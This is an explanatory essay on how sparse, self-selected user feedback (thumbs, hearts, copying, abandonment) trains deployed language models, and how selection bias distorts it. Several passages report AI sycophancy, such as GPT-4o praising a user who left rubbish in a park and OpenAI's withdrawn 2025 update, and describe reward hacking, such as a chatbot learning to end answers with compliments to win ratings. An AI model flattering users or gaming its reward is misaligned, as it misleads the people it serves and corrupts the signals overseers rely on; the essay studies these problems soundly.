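# Selection bias in the user feedback that trains deployed language models

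## How user reactions become training data

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants record how people react to the answers, and several of the largest use that record to train later models. Some of the record is explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two answers, or a written comment. The rest is implicit feedback, a judgement that the company infers from behaviour, such as whether the user copies the answer, edits it, rephrases the question or leaves. A feedback metric is a number that a company calculates from either kind of feedback and uses to train or choose models. The simplest is the share of thumbs ratings that are thumbs-up.

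Few users ever click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and those who do (the raters) differ from those who don't. Survey researchers and designers of systems that recommend films or products from customer ratings have worked on this problem for decades. Language models complicate it further because the ratings are used to train the model being rated, so the reactions of a few users change the answers everyone gets.

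### From one click to a changed model

The clearest public account of the whole route comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they trained the company's chatbot, Meta AI, on heart emojis. A user holds a finger on an answer and picks the heart, which the team calls a Love Reaction. About one model message in a thousand gets one. (The team files these hearts under implicit signals, but since users give them deliberately they count as explicit feedback in the sense above.)

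When a user gives an answer a heart, the company logs the answer with the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and labels it 1. An answer without a heart is labeled 0, whether the user disliked it, liked it but didn't react, or didn't know the heart was there.

Staff then usually filter the log before training, so the data reflects the company's choices as well as users' behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filters conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the conversations.

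The chatbot's training score comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Hearts can't supply the score directly, because the chatbot will write answers that nobody has reacted to yet. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples. They made hearts a tenth of the set, a hundred times their natural share, so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Given a conversation and a candidate answer, it estimates the chance that a user would give the answer a heart.

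Fine-tuning then changes the chatbot itself. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains it further, on much less material, adjusting the same internal numbers so that the model behaves in a particular way. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such examples are expensive, and that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning takes advantage of this. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues warn that without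 this penalty, the chatbot may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

In Meta's case, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to a prompt, and the team trained it on the best-scoring one. Predicted hearts were one of the three scores used. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models that the team had trained on paid annotators' judgements.

Companies tend to begin serving a new version with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new model and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Han and colleagues ran at least a million prompts through each version they tested. With the version trained most strongly to earn Love Reactions, the rate of those reactions rose from about 0.10% to 0.128%. If a company likes such a result, it releases the model, people react to the new answers, and those reactions go into the next log, which completes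 the feedback loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes coding tools, can complete this loop in about five hours.

A click influences the chatbot indirectly, through a predictor, rather than by storing the liked answer for reuse. The click slightly adjusts the predictor, the predictor scores thousands of new answers to other people's questions, and training on those scores changes the chatbot. Reactions to one message in a thousand can therefore set the tone of the other 999.

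### Why companies want the data

One reason to train on user feedback is that it comes from real tasks. Jackson and colleagues train their coding model mainly in simulated programming environments, and they report that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. With real users, there is no need to guess how a person would behave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how varied real requests are, using 500 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million exchanges with ChatGPT. The average distance in meaning between requests was 0.865, against 0.751 and 0.848 for two well-known datasets labelled by annotators. The gap to the second dataset is small, so I would not rely on variety alone. A better argument may be that these are the requests the product actually has to handle.

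User data is also abundant. Jin and colleagues note that it grows with use, whereas annotated data grows with the labelling budget. Even at one heart per thousand messages, Meta's team had 100,000 hearted conversations to train on. A single rating can also supply a whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, when a user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if that user has opted out of training in general. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on individual subscribers' interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. Those interactions include thumbs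 ratings and the suggestions that programmers accept or modify.

User feedback can also reveal failures that automated tests miss. Many developers test models by asking another language model to judge the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared revisions that a model made with and without access to the user's feedback, partly on synthetic cases where they knew the right fix. Revisions that used the feedback resolved the problem significantly more often. But when the problem could be fixed only with the feedback, the automated judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. A developer relying on those judges would have concluded that the feedback was useless.

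After GitHub trained Copilot on the interactions of Microsoft employees, programmers accepted more of its suggestions in several languages. But acceptance is itself a user reaction, so the increase doesn't show whether the code was better.

### A content user and a good answer

Satisfaction is whether the user is content with an answer at the time. Quality is whether the answer serves the user, as judged on informed reflection, and it includes correctness. The two often go together. For example, a program that crashes is low in quality and usually leaves the user dissatisfied. But a user may also be dissatisfied with a correct answer because it is unwelcome.

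The Decoder describes a person who asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that the park had no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. The reply from GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. The same person could easily have given the human reply a thumbs-down and the chatbot's a thumbs-up, and a company that saw only those ratings would then rank the worse answer higher.

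Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not take their side. The sycophantic answers also made participants less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about, by 28% when the conflict was hypothetical and 10% when it was their own.

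In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model under different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants and gave the accuracy-first version an average satisfaction score of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. Accuracy and satisfaction were measured on different tasks, so no participant knowingly chose a false answer over a true one. The accuracy-first version may also have scored lower because its manner was colder. Still, a company choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the version more likely to accept a user's wrong answer.

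A reward model trained on these reactions has the same weakness. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

Training can then widen the gap through reward hacking, which means raising the score a model is trained on without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a chatbot might learn to end every answer with a compliment because doing so earns more thumbs-up. The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The best-known warning is from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*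 (OpenAI, 2025) describes the episode.

### Annotators have to judge, users can choose

Before companies trained models on users' reactions, they trained them on the judgements of paid workers, and most still do both. The classic case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model learned from all of them. Contractors could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but otherwise they had to judge the answers even if they had no feelings about them.

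Annotators have weaknesses too. They did not write the prompts, so they may misread what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Han and colleagues used heart reactions because they doubted that experts following a rulebook share the priorities of everyday users. Nie and colleagues had millions of real interactions but kept annotators' preferences as their main reward. User signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control what went into the annotated data.

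Annotators judge nearly every item in a sample that researchers drew, whereas users choose which interactions to rate. The participation rate, the share of interactions that receive explicit feedback, is often below a few percent, and those interactions are not a random sample. Selection bias is the error that arises when rated interactions differ systematically from unrated ones.

Some selection bias is fairly harmless. Suppose programmers rate answers more often than cooks do, but within each group the rating habit has nothing to do with how good the answer was. The company knows which conversations were about code, so it can count each group according to its true share of the traffic. The harder case is what statisticians call missing not at random: the chance that a rating is absent depends on what the rating would have been. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias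 in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that chatbot ratings are of this kind, because people sometimes rate when an answer delights them and far more often when something breaks. In symbols,

P(rated | dissatisfied) > P(rated | satisfied).

More traffic does not reduce the selection bias. Ten times as many conversations will bring in roughly ten times as many ratings with the same bias, so the company's estimate becomes more precise but no more accurate on average.

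Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations, each with a different user, and 80,000 of those users are satisfied and 20,000 dissatisfied. Satisfied users leave a rating 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 3% of the time. All raters are honest, so satisfied ones give a thumbs-up and dissatisfied ones a thumbs-down. The response ratio, which is dissatisfied users' rating rate divided by satisfied users' rating rate, is 6. This ratio is not extreme, since Morandi and Viswanathan ran simulations with ratios from 1 to 30.

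The company can count the conversations, the thumbs-up and the thumbs-down, but it cannot observe the 80%, the 0.5% or the 3%.

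## Asking users for ratings, and who answers

What a company asks of its users affects how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. A thumbs-up takes a second, while explaining what went wrong can take longer than asking the original question. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) compared the feedback tools in 32 products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. The tools were often hard to find and confusingly worded, and they offered users little in return.

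### What each instrument records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click and shows the company whether the user approved, but not why. A thumbs-down on a recipe might mean that the oven temperature was wrong or that the user has no oven, and the two look identical in the log. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of what stops people giving chatbots useful feedback, cites earlier work in which thumbs and short replies were noisy, sparse and skewed towards coarse accept-or-reject judgements. Users still preferred thumbs to stars, text links and flags when Frik and colleagues asked them, though they thought thumbs less suitable for serious problems.

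*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a plugin through which people contribute their chatbot conversations for public use. They can rate a whole conversation afterwards or rate each answer as it arrives. Rating each answer shows which one went wrong and spares users from rereading the conversation. But an immediate rating is better evidence of satisfaction than of quality, because users judge early. A programmer, for example, may approve of a piece of code before running it. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT users could not change a rating once they had submitted it, so a programmer whose code crashed an hour later could not take back the thumbs-up.

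Star ratings let users record how strongly they feel, but people use the scale differently. One person gives five stars to anything that works, while another reserves five stars for something exceptional. A company could adjust for these habits if it had many ratings from each person, but most people rate rarely or never.

In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same question and the user picks one. This avoids the problem of each user rating on a private scale, and it produces the same kind of data that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model for InstructGPT. But it takes more effort, because the user has to read two answers instead of one, and the choice alone doesn't show whether both answers were right or both were wrong.

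By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes asked users to choose between two answers shown side by side. A year earlier, users who regenerated an answer could already say whether the new one was better, worse or the same. People probably regenerate most often when the first answer has disappointed them, so these comparisons come from an unusual set of conversations. With side-by-side choices, the company can pick the conversations itself. If it picks them at random and counts how many people decline to choose, it knows much more about the missing ratings than it does with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

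After a user rates a response, the interface can offer a menu of reasons. In 2023, ChatGPT followed either thumb with a text box and checkboxes based on the common goals that AI systems be helpful, honest and harmless. By 2024, a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaint categories instead. Menu choices are quick to make and easy to count, but a complaint that fits none of the categories will probably be filed under the wrong one or go unrecorded.

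Written comments can contain far more, including what the right answer would have been, but the user has to write them and a person or a model has to interpret them. The extra detail can be valuable. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took ChatGPT users' feedback on non-factual answers, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts.

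Pop-up surveys let the company choose what to ask and when. It can ask whether the user got what they came for, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer doesn't record. The company also decides who sees the survey, so it can draw a random sample and measure how many people decline to answer. But the survey interrupts users, and someone in a hurry may click any answer to close it.

There is some evidence for collecting more than one kind of feedback. Frik and colleagues describe an experiment that compared yes-or-no ratings, free text and menus of reasons for failure as training data. Combining several kinds gave the best results, and feedback on particular parts of a system was more useful than feedback on its overall output.

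### How ChatGPT users described their feedback

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after its launch. They recruited people through their own social media accounts, through forums popular with developers and active ChatGPT users, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They mainly sought people who had given feedback, and they warn that the sample doesn't statistically represent ChatGPT's users or its raters.

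Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were the most common form of feedback. 76% of respondents had used them, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. Almost everyone who had given feedback found it easy. When asked what kind of feedback was most useful, the 152 people who had written comments mostly mentioned technical faults and the speed or quality of answers. Fewer mentioned false information, and fewer still mentioned bias or social harm.

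Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the interface encourages simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourages users from discussing the system with one another. Each user gives feedback alone, and only on responses they have already received. OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful output when it launched ChatGPT, and until the end of 2022 it ran a contest with prizes of $500 in credits for useful feedback. Even so, the commenters rarely wrote to raise social or ethical concerns.

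It is hard to say how much of this pattern comes from the interface, because all the respondents used nearly the same one. Most of them used ChatGPT to answer questions or draft text, and people with those needs might complain about performance whatever buttons they had. An experiment that randomly assigned users different feedback forms could separate the two explanations. The argument about isolation is stronger because it follows from the interface's design. A person can't use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to say that an answer was fine for them but would mislead a beginner, or to reply to someone who disagrees.

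### How many interactions get a rating

The most detailed participation figures come from inside Google. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied Cider Chat, an assistant that Google's own programmers use, over nine weeks in spring 2025. They randomly sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests, the median number. These programmers sent about 36,000 prompts in about 6,300 conversations. They rated roughly 200 answers, in about 120 conversations.

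Those clicks amount to ratings on 0.6% of answers but 2% of conversations, because a conversation can have many answers and counts as rated if any one of them is. Each conversation belongs to one programmer, so at most 120 of the 372 programmers, about a third, rated anything. The true number may be much smaller, because one person could have rated several conversations.

Morandi and Viswanathan give a range of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots and other language-model systems in commercial use. They take it from Morandi's earlier publication with Gupta, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025). The range is plausible compared with the Google figure, but it spans a factor of ten, which makes it little help in planning for a particular product.

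| Product | Reaction | Participation rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Heart | about 0.1% | the chatbot's messages |
| Cider Chat (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs | 0.6% | answers |
| Cider Chat (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs | 2% | conversations |
| Various commercial systems (Morandi and Viswanathan) | Any explicit feedback | 0.5% to 5% | interactions |

The 76% in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey is the share of a specially recruited group who had ever used the thumbs, so it doesn't belong in this table. More than half of those thumbs users said they rated at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, which seems far too high next to 0.6%. Part of the gap may come from faulty memory, and part comes from the difference in units. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a day, sends twenty messages and rates one answer can truthfully say they rate every time, even though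 they rate only 5% of the answers.

Ratings can mislead when satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in how often they rate, but a low participation rate alone does not make them misleading. Survey researchers learned this long ago from studying unreturned questionnaires. In the earlier example, 80% of users were satisfied, but they left only 400 thumbs-up while dissatisfied users left 600 thumbs-down, so only 40% of the ratings were positive. If both groups had rated 1% of the time, the company would still have received a thousand ratings, but 800 would have been thumbs-up, matching the true 80%.

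A standard formula from survey research gives the size of the error:

error = covariance between satisfaction and the chance of rating ÷ average chance of rating.

Here satisfaction is 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and the covariance measures how satisfaction and the chance of rating vary together. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.005 − 0.03), or −0.004. Dividing by the average chance of rating, 0.01, gives −0.4, so the ratings understate satisfaction by 40 percentage points. Because the average is in the denominator, a small difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate causes a much larger error when almost nobody rates. If everyone had been 50 percentage points more likely to rate, the same covariance would have produced an error of less than one point.

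### Why people bother

Most users have little to gain from rating. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate at Google to programmers' unwillingness to interrupt their work. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 78 people in their survey who had not given feedback through ChatGPT why they hadn't. The most common answer, from 27, was that they hadn't known they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and felt no need. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing.

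People who wrote comments often wanted to influence the technology. Cooper and Zafiroglu let them select several motives and gave double weight to the main one. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, compared with 94 for commenting on a particular use, 74 for reporting a fault and 73 for suggesting a feature. Survey researchers have similarly found that people are more willing to answer questionnaires about subjects that interest them. But writing a comment takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so these motives may not explain why people leave those ratings.

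Users are probably more likely to click a rating when they feel strongly about an answer. Star ratings on shopping sites are typically mostly fives, with a smaller number of ones and few in between. One explanation is that customers with moderate opinions see little point in sharing them. If chatbot ratings follow the same pattern, as Morandi and Viswanathan expect, they will include few ratings of ordinary useful answers, which may be most of what a chatbot produces.

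People have a strong motive to complain when complaining can get something fixed. A customer who complains about a broken kettle may get a new one, but a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down usually gets nothing, at least in that conversation. Only 17 of Cooper and Zafiroglu's 152 commenters had heard back from OpenAI. Typing "that's wrong, try again" is more rewarding because the chatbot responds at once.

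Habit and low effort are harder to observe. Someone who has used the thumbs buttons a few times may keep rating answers they have no strong feelings about. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to have rated an answer. This could reflect habit, or simply that daily users see the buttons more often.

### Who the raters are

Users come from a much wider range of backgrounds than a few dozen annotators do, so by that comparison it is fair for Frik and colleagues to call user feedback a representative way to monitor AI systems. But the users who click to give a rating may not be representative of everyone who uses the product.

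The best evidence suggests that heavy and technically minded users are more likely to give feedback. Besides the link with daily use, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that people who had used AI or data-science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both links were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale called Cramér's V, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The survey understates any difference between raters and other users, because it recruited so few people who had never given feedback.

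Heavy users would have more influence even if everyone rated the same share of their messages. If that share were 1%, someone who sends a hundred messages a week would contribute about one rating a week, while someone who sends two would contribute about one a year. A company that wants the ratings to represent the average user rather than the average message has to limit how much each person's ratings count.

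Much less is known about age and language. Over three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, but this partly reflects where Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited and who used ChatGPT in its first six months. The type of feedback people gave varied little between demographic groups, except that people in some regions were more likely to write comments. Only nine respondents were from Asia, though, so the survey is weak evidence about regional differences worldwide. Most respondents reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. Among those who did, language and internet connection were the most common. Language barriers probably mean fewer comments from people who aren't comfortable in the interface's language.

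These gaps matter because groups can want different things. Frik and colleagues describe a survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. The models' rankings varied between groups, and the average scores hid minority preferences. If few people in a group give ratings, the company may never notice that the group prefers a different model.

The kind of task may matter more than the user's demographics. In one deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, selection differed by more than 28 to 1 between types of interaction. No demographic difference in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey is nearly as large, although the two are measured differently. If people mostly rate one kind of task, a model can look poor overall because it does poorly at that task.

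### Do raters lean negative?

It is easy to confuse two versions of this claim. It can mean that thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, or that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones, which makes the response ratio greater than 1. Selection bias depends on the response ratio. Suppose 95% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate. About 83% of the ratings will then be thumbs-up, and yet the raters are still gloomier than users as a whole. If all raters are honest, the relationship is

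odds of a thumbs-up among raters = odds of satisfaction among all users ÷ response ratio.

The most extreme example of a negative lean is the deployment with the 28-to-1 difference. Morandi and Viswanathan report that its raw ratings implied a quality of 34%, while the corrected figure was 83%. If the response ratio was the same throughout, dissatisfied users must have been about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

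The evidence for this is thin. The figures come from the earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi, a defensive publication, which inventors release so that nobody else can patent their idea. The 83% is an estimate from a correction method, not a count of good answers. When Morandi and Viswanathan later tried the disclosure's core method on simulated ratings, it estimated quality at 36% when the true figure was 62%. That method adjusts for how often people rate each topic, but it assumes that the ratings within a topic represent everyone who asked about it. If the same method produced the 83%, the gap of 49 points came from people rating topics with weaker answers far more often, and it reveals little about whether an annoyed user is more likely to leave a rating than a contented one with the same kind of question.

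Morandi and Viswanathan also say that industry surveys find between 1.5 and 6 negative reactions for each positive one across software, online shopping and customer support, though they don't name the surveys. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey adds a little more support, since 17 of its non-raters kept quiet because they were satisfied and only one because complaining seemed pointless. But 78 people is a small sample, and the survey didn't establish how many of the others were satisfied.

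By contrast, ratings of Anthropic's Claude were mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, examined about 435,000 ratings from January to November 2025 and found that between 77% and 84% were thumbs-up in every month. The paper warns that raters are a self-selected group whose interactions may differ from typical ones. The counts also can't be used to estimate how many people rate, because the sample has almost exactly 42,857 ratings in each full month, evidently a fixed quota.

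Claude's figures show that chatbot ratings aren't always mostly complaints, but they don't show how much more likely dissatisfied users are to rate than satisfied ones. If both groups were equally likely to rate, 82% thumbs-up would mean that 82% of users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users were six times as likely to rate, about 96% of users would be satisfied. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate, about 70% would be. None of these rates is implausible for a popular product.

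Online reviews can lean positive because people mostly buy things they expect to like, so the pool of possible reviewers is already favourable. Chatbot users don't choose the answers they get, but those who dislike a chatbot enough to leave stop rating it, and the people who remain are easier to please.

The design of the channel can push ratings either way. At the extreme, it allows only one verdict, as with Meta's hearts, which record only approval, or a link for reporting a problem, which records only complaints. Smaller differences in effort could matter too. If a thumbs-down opens a menu and a thumbs-up doesn't, some users will learn that complaining means extra work. Ratings may also depend on who sees them. Before YouTube hid dislike counts in 2021, a dislike was partly a message to other viewers, whereas only the company sees a chatbot user's rating.

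Feedback to chatbots may depend most on whether complaining helps the user. At Google, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of programmers' prompts and positive sentiment in about 1%. They suggest that users often have to say what is wrong to get a better answer, but don't need to say thank you. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, likewise found that complaints were frequent in users' later messages and praise was rare. Chatbot users may therefore type their complaints and use the thumbs buttons for praise, which would help explain why Claude's thumbs ratings are so positive. The comparison is only suggestive, because the products and their users differ. A customer-support bot would probably get more thumbs-down ratings, because people come to it with a problem and may hope that a bad rating will bring a human to help.

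Morandi and Viswanathan treat the response ratio as a property of the feedback buttons, which a company can estimate once and reuse for later models until the buttons change. That seems too optimistic if raters' habits also depend on the model. The share of thumbs-up for Claude rose from 77.1% in January 2025 to 83.7% in October. Better answers could have caused the rise, but so could more flattering answers or the departure of users who used to complain.

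## Reading feedback from what users do

Implicit feedback comes from every user, including those who never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and it takes them no extra effort. This avoids much of the participation problem, but the company has to work out what the behaviour meant, because each common signal is consistent with both a good answer and a bad one.

| Signal | What the log records | Reading if the answer was good | Reading if the answer was bad |
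|---|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | No further message within a set time | The user had what they needed | The user gave up |
| Rephrasing | A new message close in meaning to the last one | The answer helped the user ask a sharper question | The chatbot misunderstood |
| Regenerating | A click on the button for a new answer | The user wants a second option | The first answer was useless |
| Copying | A click on the copy button, or selected text | The user is putting the text to work | The user is checking it elsewhere, or showing a friend the mistake |
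| Accepting or editing code | The keystroke that accepts a suggestion, and how much of the code survives | The code works, and edits fit it to the project | The user missed the bug, or edits repair it |
| Session length | Messages or minutes from first to last | The user is absorbed | The user is stuck |
| Return visits | Whether the same account comes back within a day, week or month | The product is useful | The problem is still unsolved |
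| Next message | The text, which a language model then labels | "Thanks" from a grateful user | "Thanks" from a user politely ending a fruitless exchange |

The task sometimes shows what a user's action means. Someone who asks for cat names and presses regenerate probably wants more names, while someone who asks why their program crashes and presses it probably got a poor explanation. Similarly, an hour with a language tutor may be an hour of learning, but an hour with an airline's support bot usually means the customer is having trouble getting help. A company that trains a model for longer conversations could be rewarding either learning or poor support.

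Code provides more evidence, because the programmer keeps working in the editor after accepting a suggestion. Acceptance alone is weak evidence that the suggestion was good, since a programmer may accept ten lines only because fixing them is quicker than typing them. A company that rewards a model for accepted suggestions is training it on that weak evidence. If nine of the ten lines are still there a week later, the evidence is better, though they may contain a bug the programmer hasn't found yet.

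Return visits are hard to connect to a particular answer, since a user may have read fifty answers before coming back. They can also be hard to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, counts logged-out users by their browser cookies, so someone who clears their cookies or switches devices looks like a new visitor.

### Good and bad abandonment

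Search companies had to interpret abandonment, when a user searches but clicks on nothing, long before chatbots. Their engineers generally treated it as a failure. Then search engines began to show weather forecasts, share prices and exchange rates on the results page, and a user who found the answer there had no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) named this case in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*. An abandonment is good if the results page meets the user's need, so that the user neither clicks nor searches again, and bad if the user gives up.

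The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from a week of the company's logs in autumn 2008. Half came from phones and half from computers, in the United States, Japan and China. A query counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. The researchers couldn't ask users what they had wanted, so they judged each query by its wording. A results page could show the answer to "1 USD in GBP", but it couldn't provide the download wanted by someone who typed "free ringtones".

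By this test, 54.8% of the abandoned phone queries in the United States might have been good abandonments, compared with 31.8% of those from computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan. These are upper bounds, because they include doubtful cases and assume an ideal results page. When Li and colleagues looked at what Google had actually shown, the results page clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries.

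The difference between devices makes abandonment harder to interpret as a feedback metric. If a company's users moved from computers to phones, a larger share of abandonments would be good even if the company's answers stayed the same.

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to tell from the way people touched their phones whether those who abandoned a search were satisfied or dissatisfied. They asked 60 participants to look up simple facts and rate their satisfaction. They also paid crowdworkers to judge abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs, using the query, a screenshot of the results and the searches just before and after. The crowdworkers judged the user satisfied in 1,565 cases and dissatisfied in 1,924. The first two judges of a query agreed 73% of the time, which suggests that satisfaction is often hard to judge even with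 a screenshot of the results.

Time spent on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. A slow reader can spend as long there as a frustrated one. Swiping was a little more informative, since users who swiped further tended to be less satisfied. A classifier that combined many such gestures was 75% accurate, better than one that used only the queries and the search session.

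A chatbot resembles a search engine that answers everything on the results page. There is usually nothing to click, and every conversation ends with an answer that gets no reply, whether it solved the problem or exhausted the user's patience. What a company can learn from a departure depends on how often each kind of user leaves:

odds of satisfaction among users who leave = odds of satisfaction among all users × (chance that a satisfied user leaves ÷ chance that a dissatisfied user leaves).

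In the earlier example, 80% of the assistant's users are satisfied, so the odds that a user is satisfied are 4 to 1. Suppose satisfied users leave after an answer 70% of the time, and dissatisfied users only 35% of the time because the rest stay to argue. The odds among users who leave are then 8 to 1, which means about 89% of them are satisfied. If the two rates were reversed, because dissatisfied users go straight to a rival product, the odds would fall to 2 to 1, or about 67% satisfied. If both groups left equally often, we could not infer anything about a user's satisfaction from the fact that they left.

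Users' behavior indicates whether an answer satisfied them. A user who gets a convincing but false answer also leaves satisfied, so neither their silence nor their actions will distinguish them from a user who got a true one.

### Stars and clicks at eBay

An early comparison of ratings with behaviour comes from eBay, which translated the titles of English-language listings for Spanish-speaking shoppers. A shopper who held the mouse over a translated title saw the original and a row of five stars for rating the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues studied 148,000 of these ratings, of about 69,000 titles, in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018). Half of the titles had a rating of five stars.

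The shoppers' star ratings were almost useless as a measure of translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated a sample of 1,000 titles, and their average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). One title for a packet of bean seeds averaged 1.0 from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. The shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the beans or the delivery. But the annotators hardly agreed with one another either, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

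When the team trained a translation model directly on the star ratings, its BLEU score fell from 28.38 to 28.19. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. The score was also 28.19 when the team shuffled the ratings at random and trained again.

The behavioural signal came from search. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay found matching English listings and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on one, the team stored its title with the query and rewarded the model for using the shopper's words in the translation. If the shopper had searched for *candado*, translating "lock" as *cerradura* would get a lower reward than using *candado*.

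This worked better, raising the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 68% and BLEU to 34.52. But a model trained on the same stored translations without the word-matching reward reached 63% and 34.39, so most of the improvement came from training on eBay titles. The word-matching reward added five percentage points on the measure it was designed to raise and about a tenth of a point on BLEU. The comparison with star ratings was also uneven, because a query shows which words the shopper wanted, while a star rating is a single number.

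### What users type next

A user's next message to a chatbot is a behavioural signal about as rich as a search query. Someone who types "that's wrong" is talking to the chatbot rather than filling in a feedback form, so the company has to infer a rating from the conversation.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort such messages into five types. Users may praise the answer ("thank you!"), repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and explain what they wanted ("No, I wanted..."), point out an error without explaining ("That's incorrect"), or ask for clarification that the answer should have included. Everything except praise counts as negative, although a request for clarification suggests that the answer was at least on the right track.

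To find these messages automatically, the researchers gave the language model Mixtral a whole conversation along with the five definitions and an example of each. They asked it to name the type and quote the user's exact words. A short program then removed any quotation the user hadn't typed and any label outside the five.

The definitions were essential. In one trial the researchers left them out and asked the model only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, with a score from 1 to 5. It returned 693 passages, and none matched the feedback a human had marked. It often quoted the user's original request, which came before any answer. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help either, because it gave over 96% of its findings the top score.

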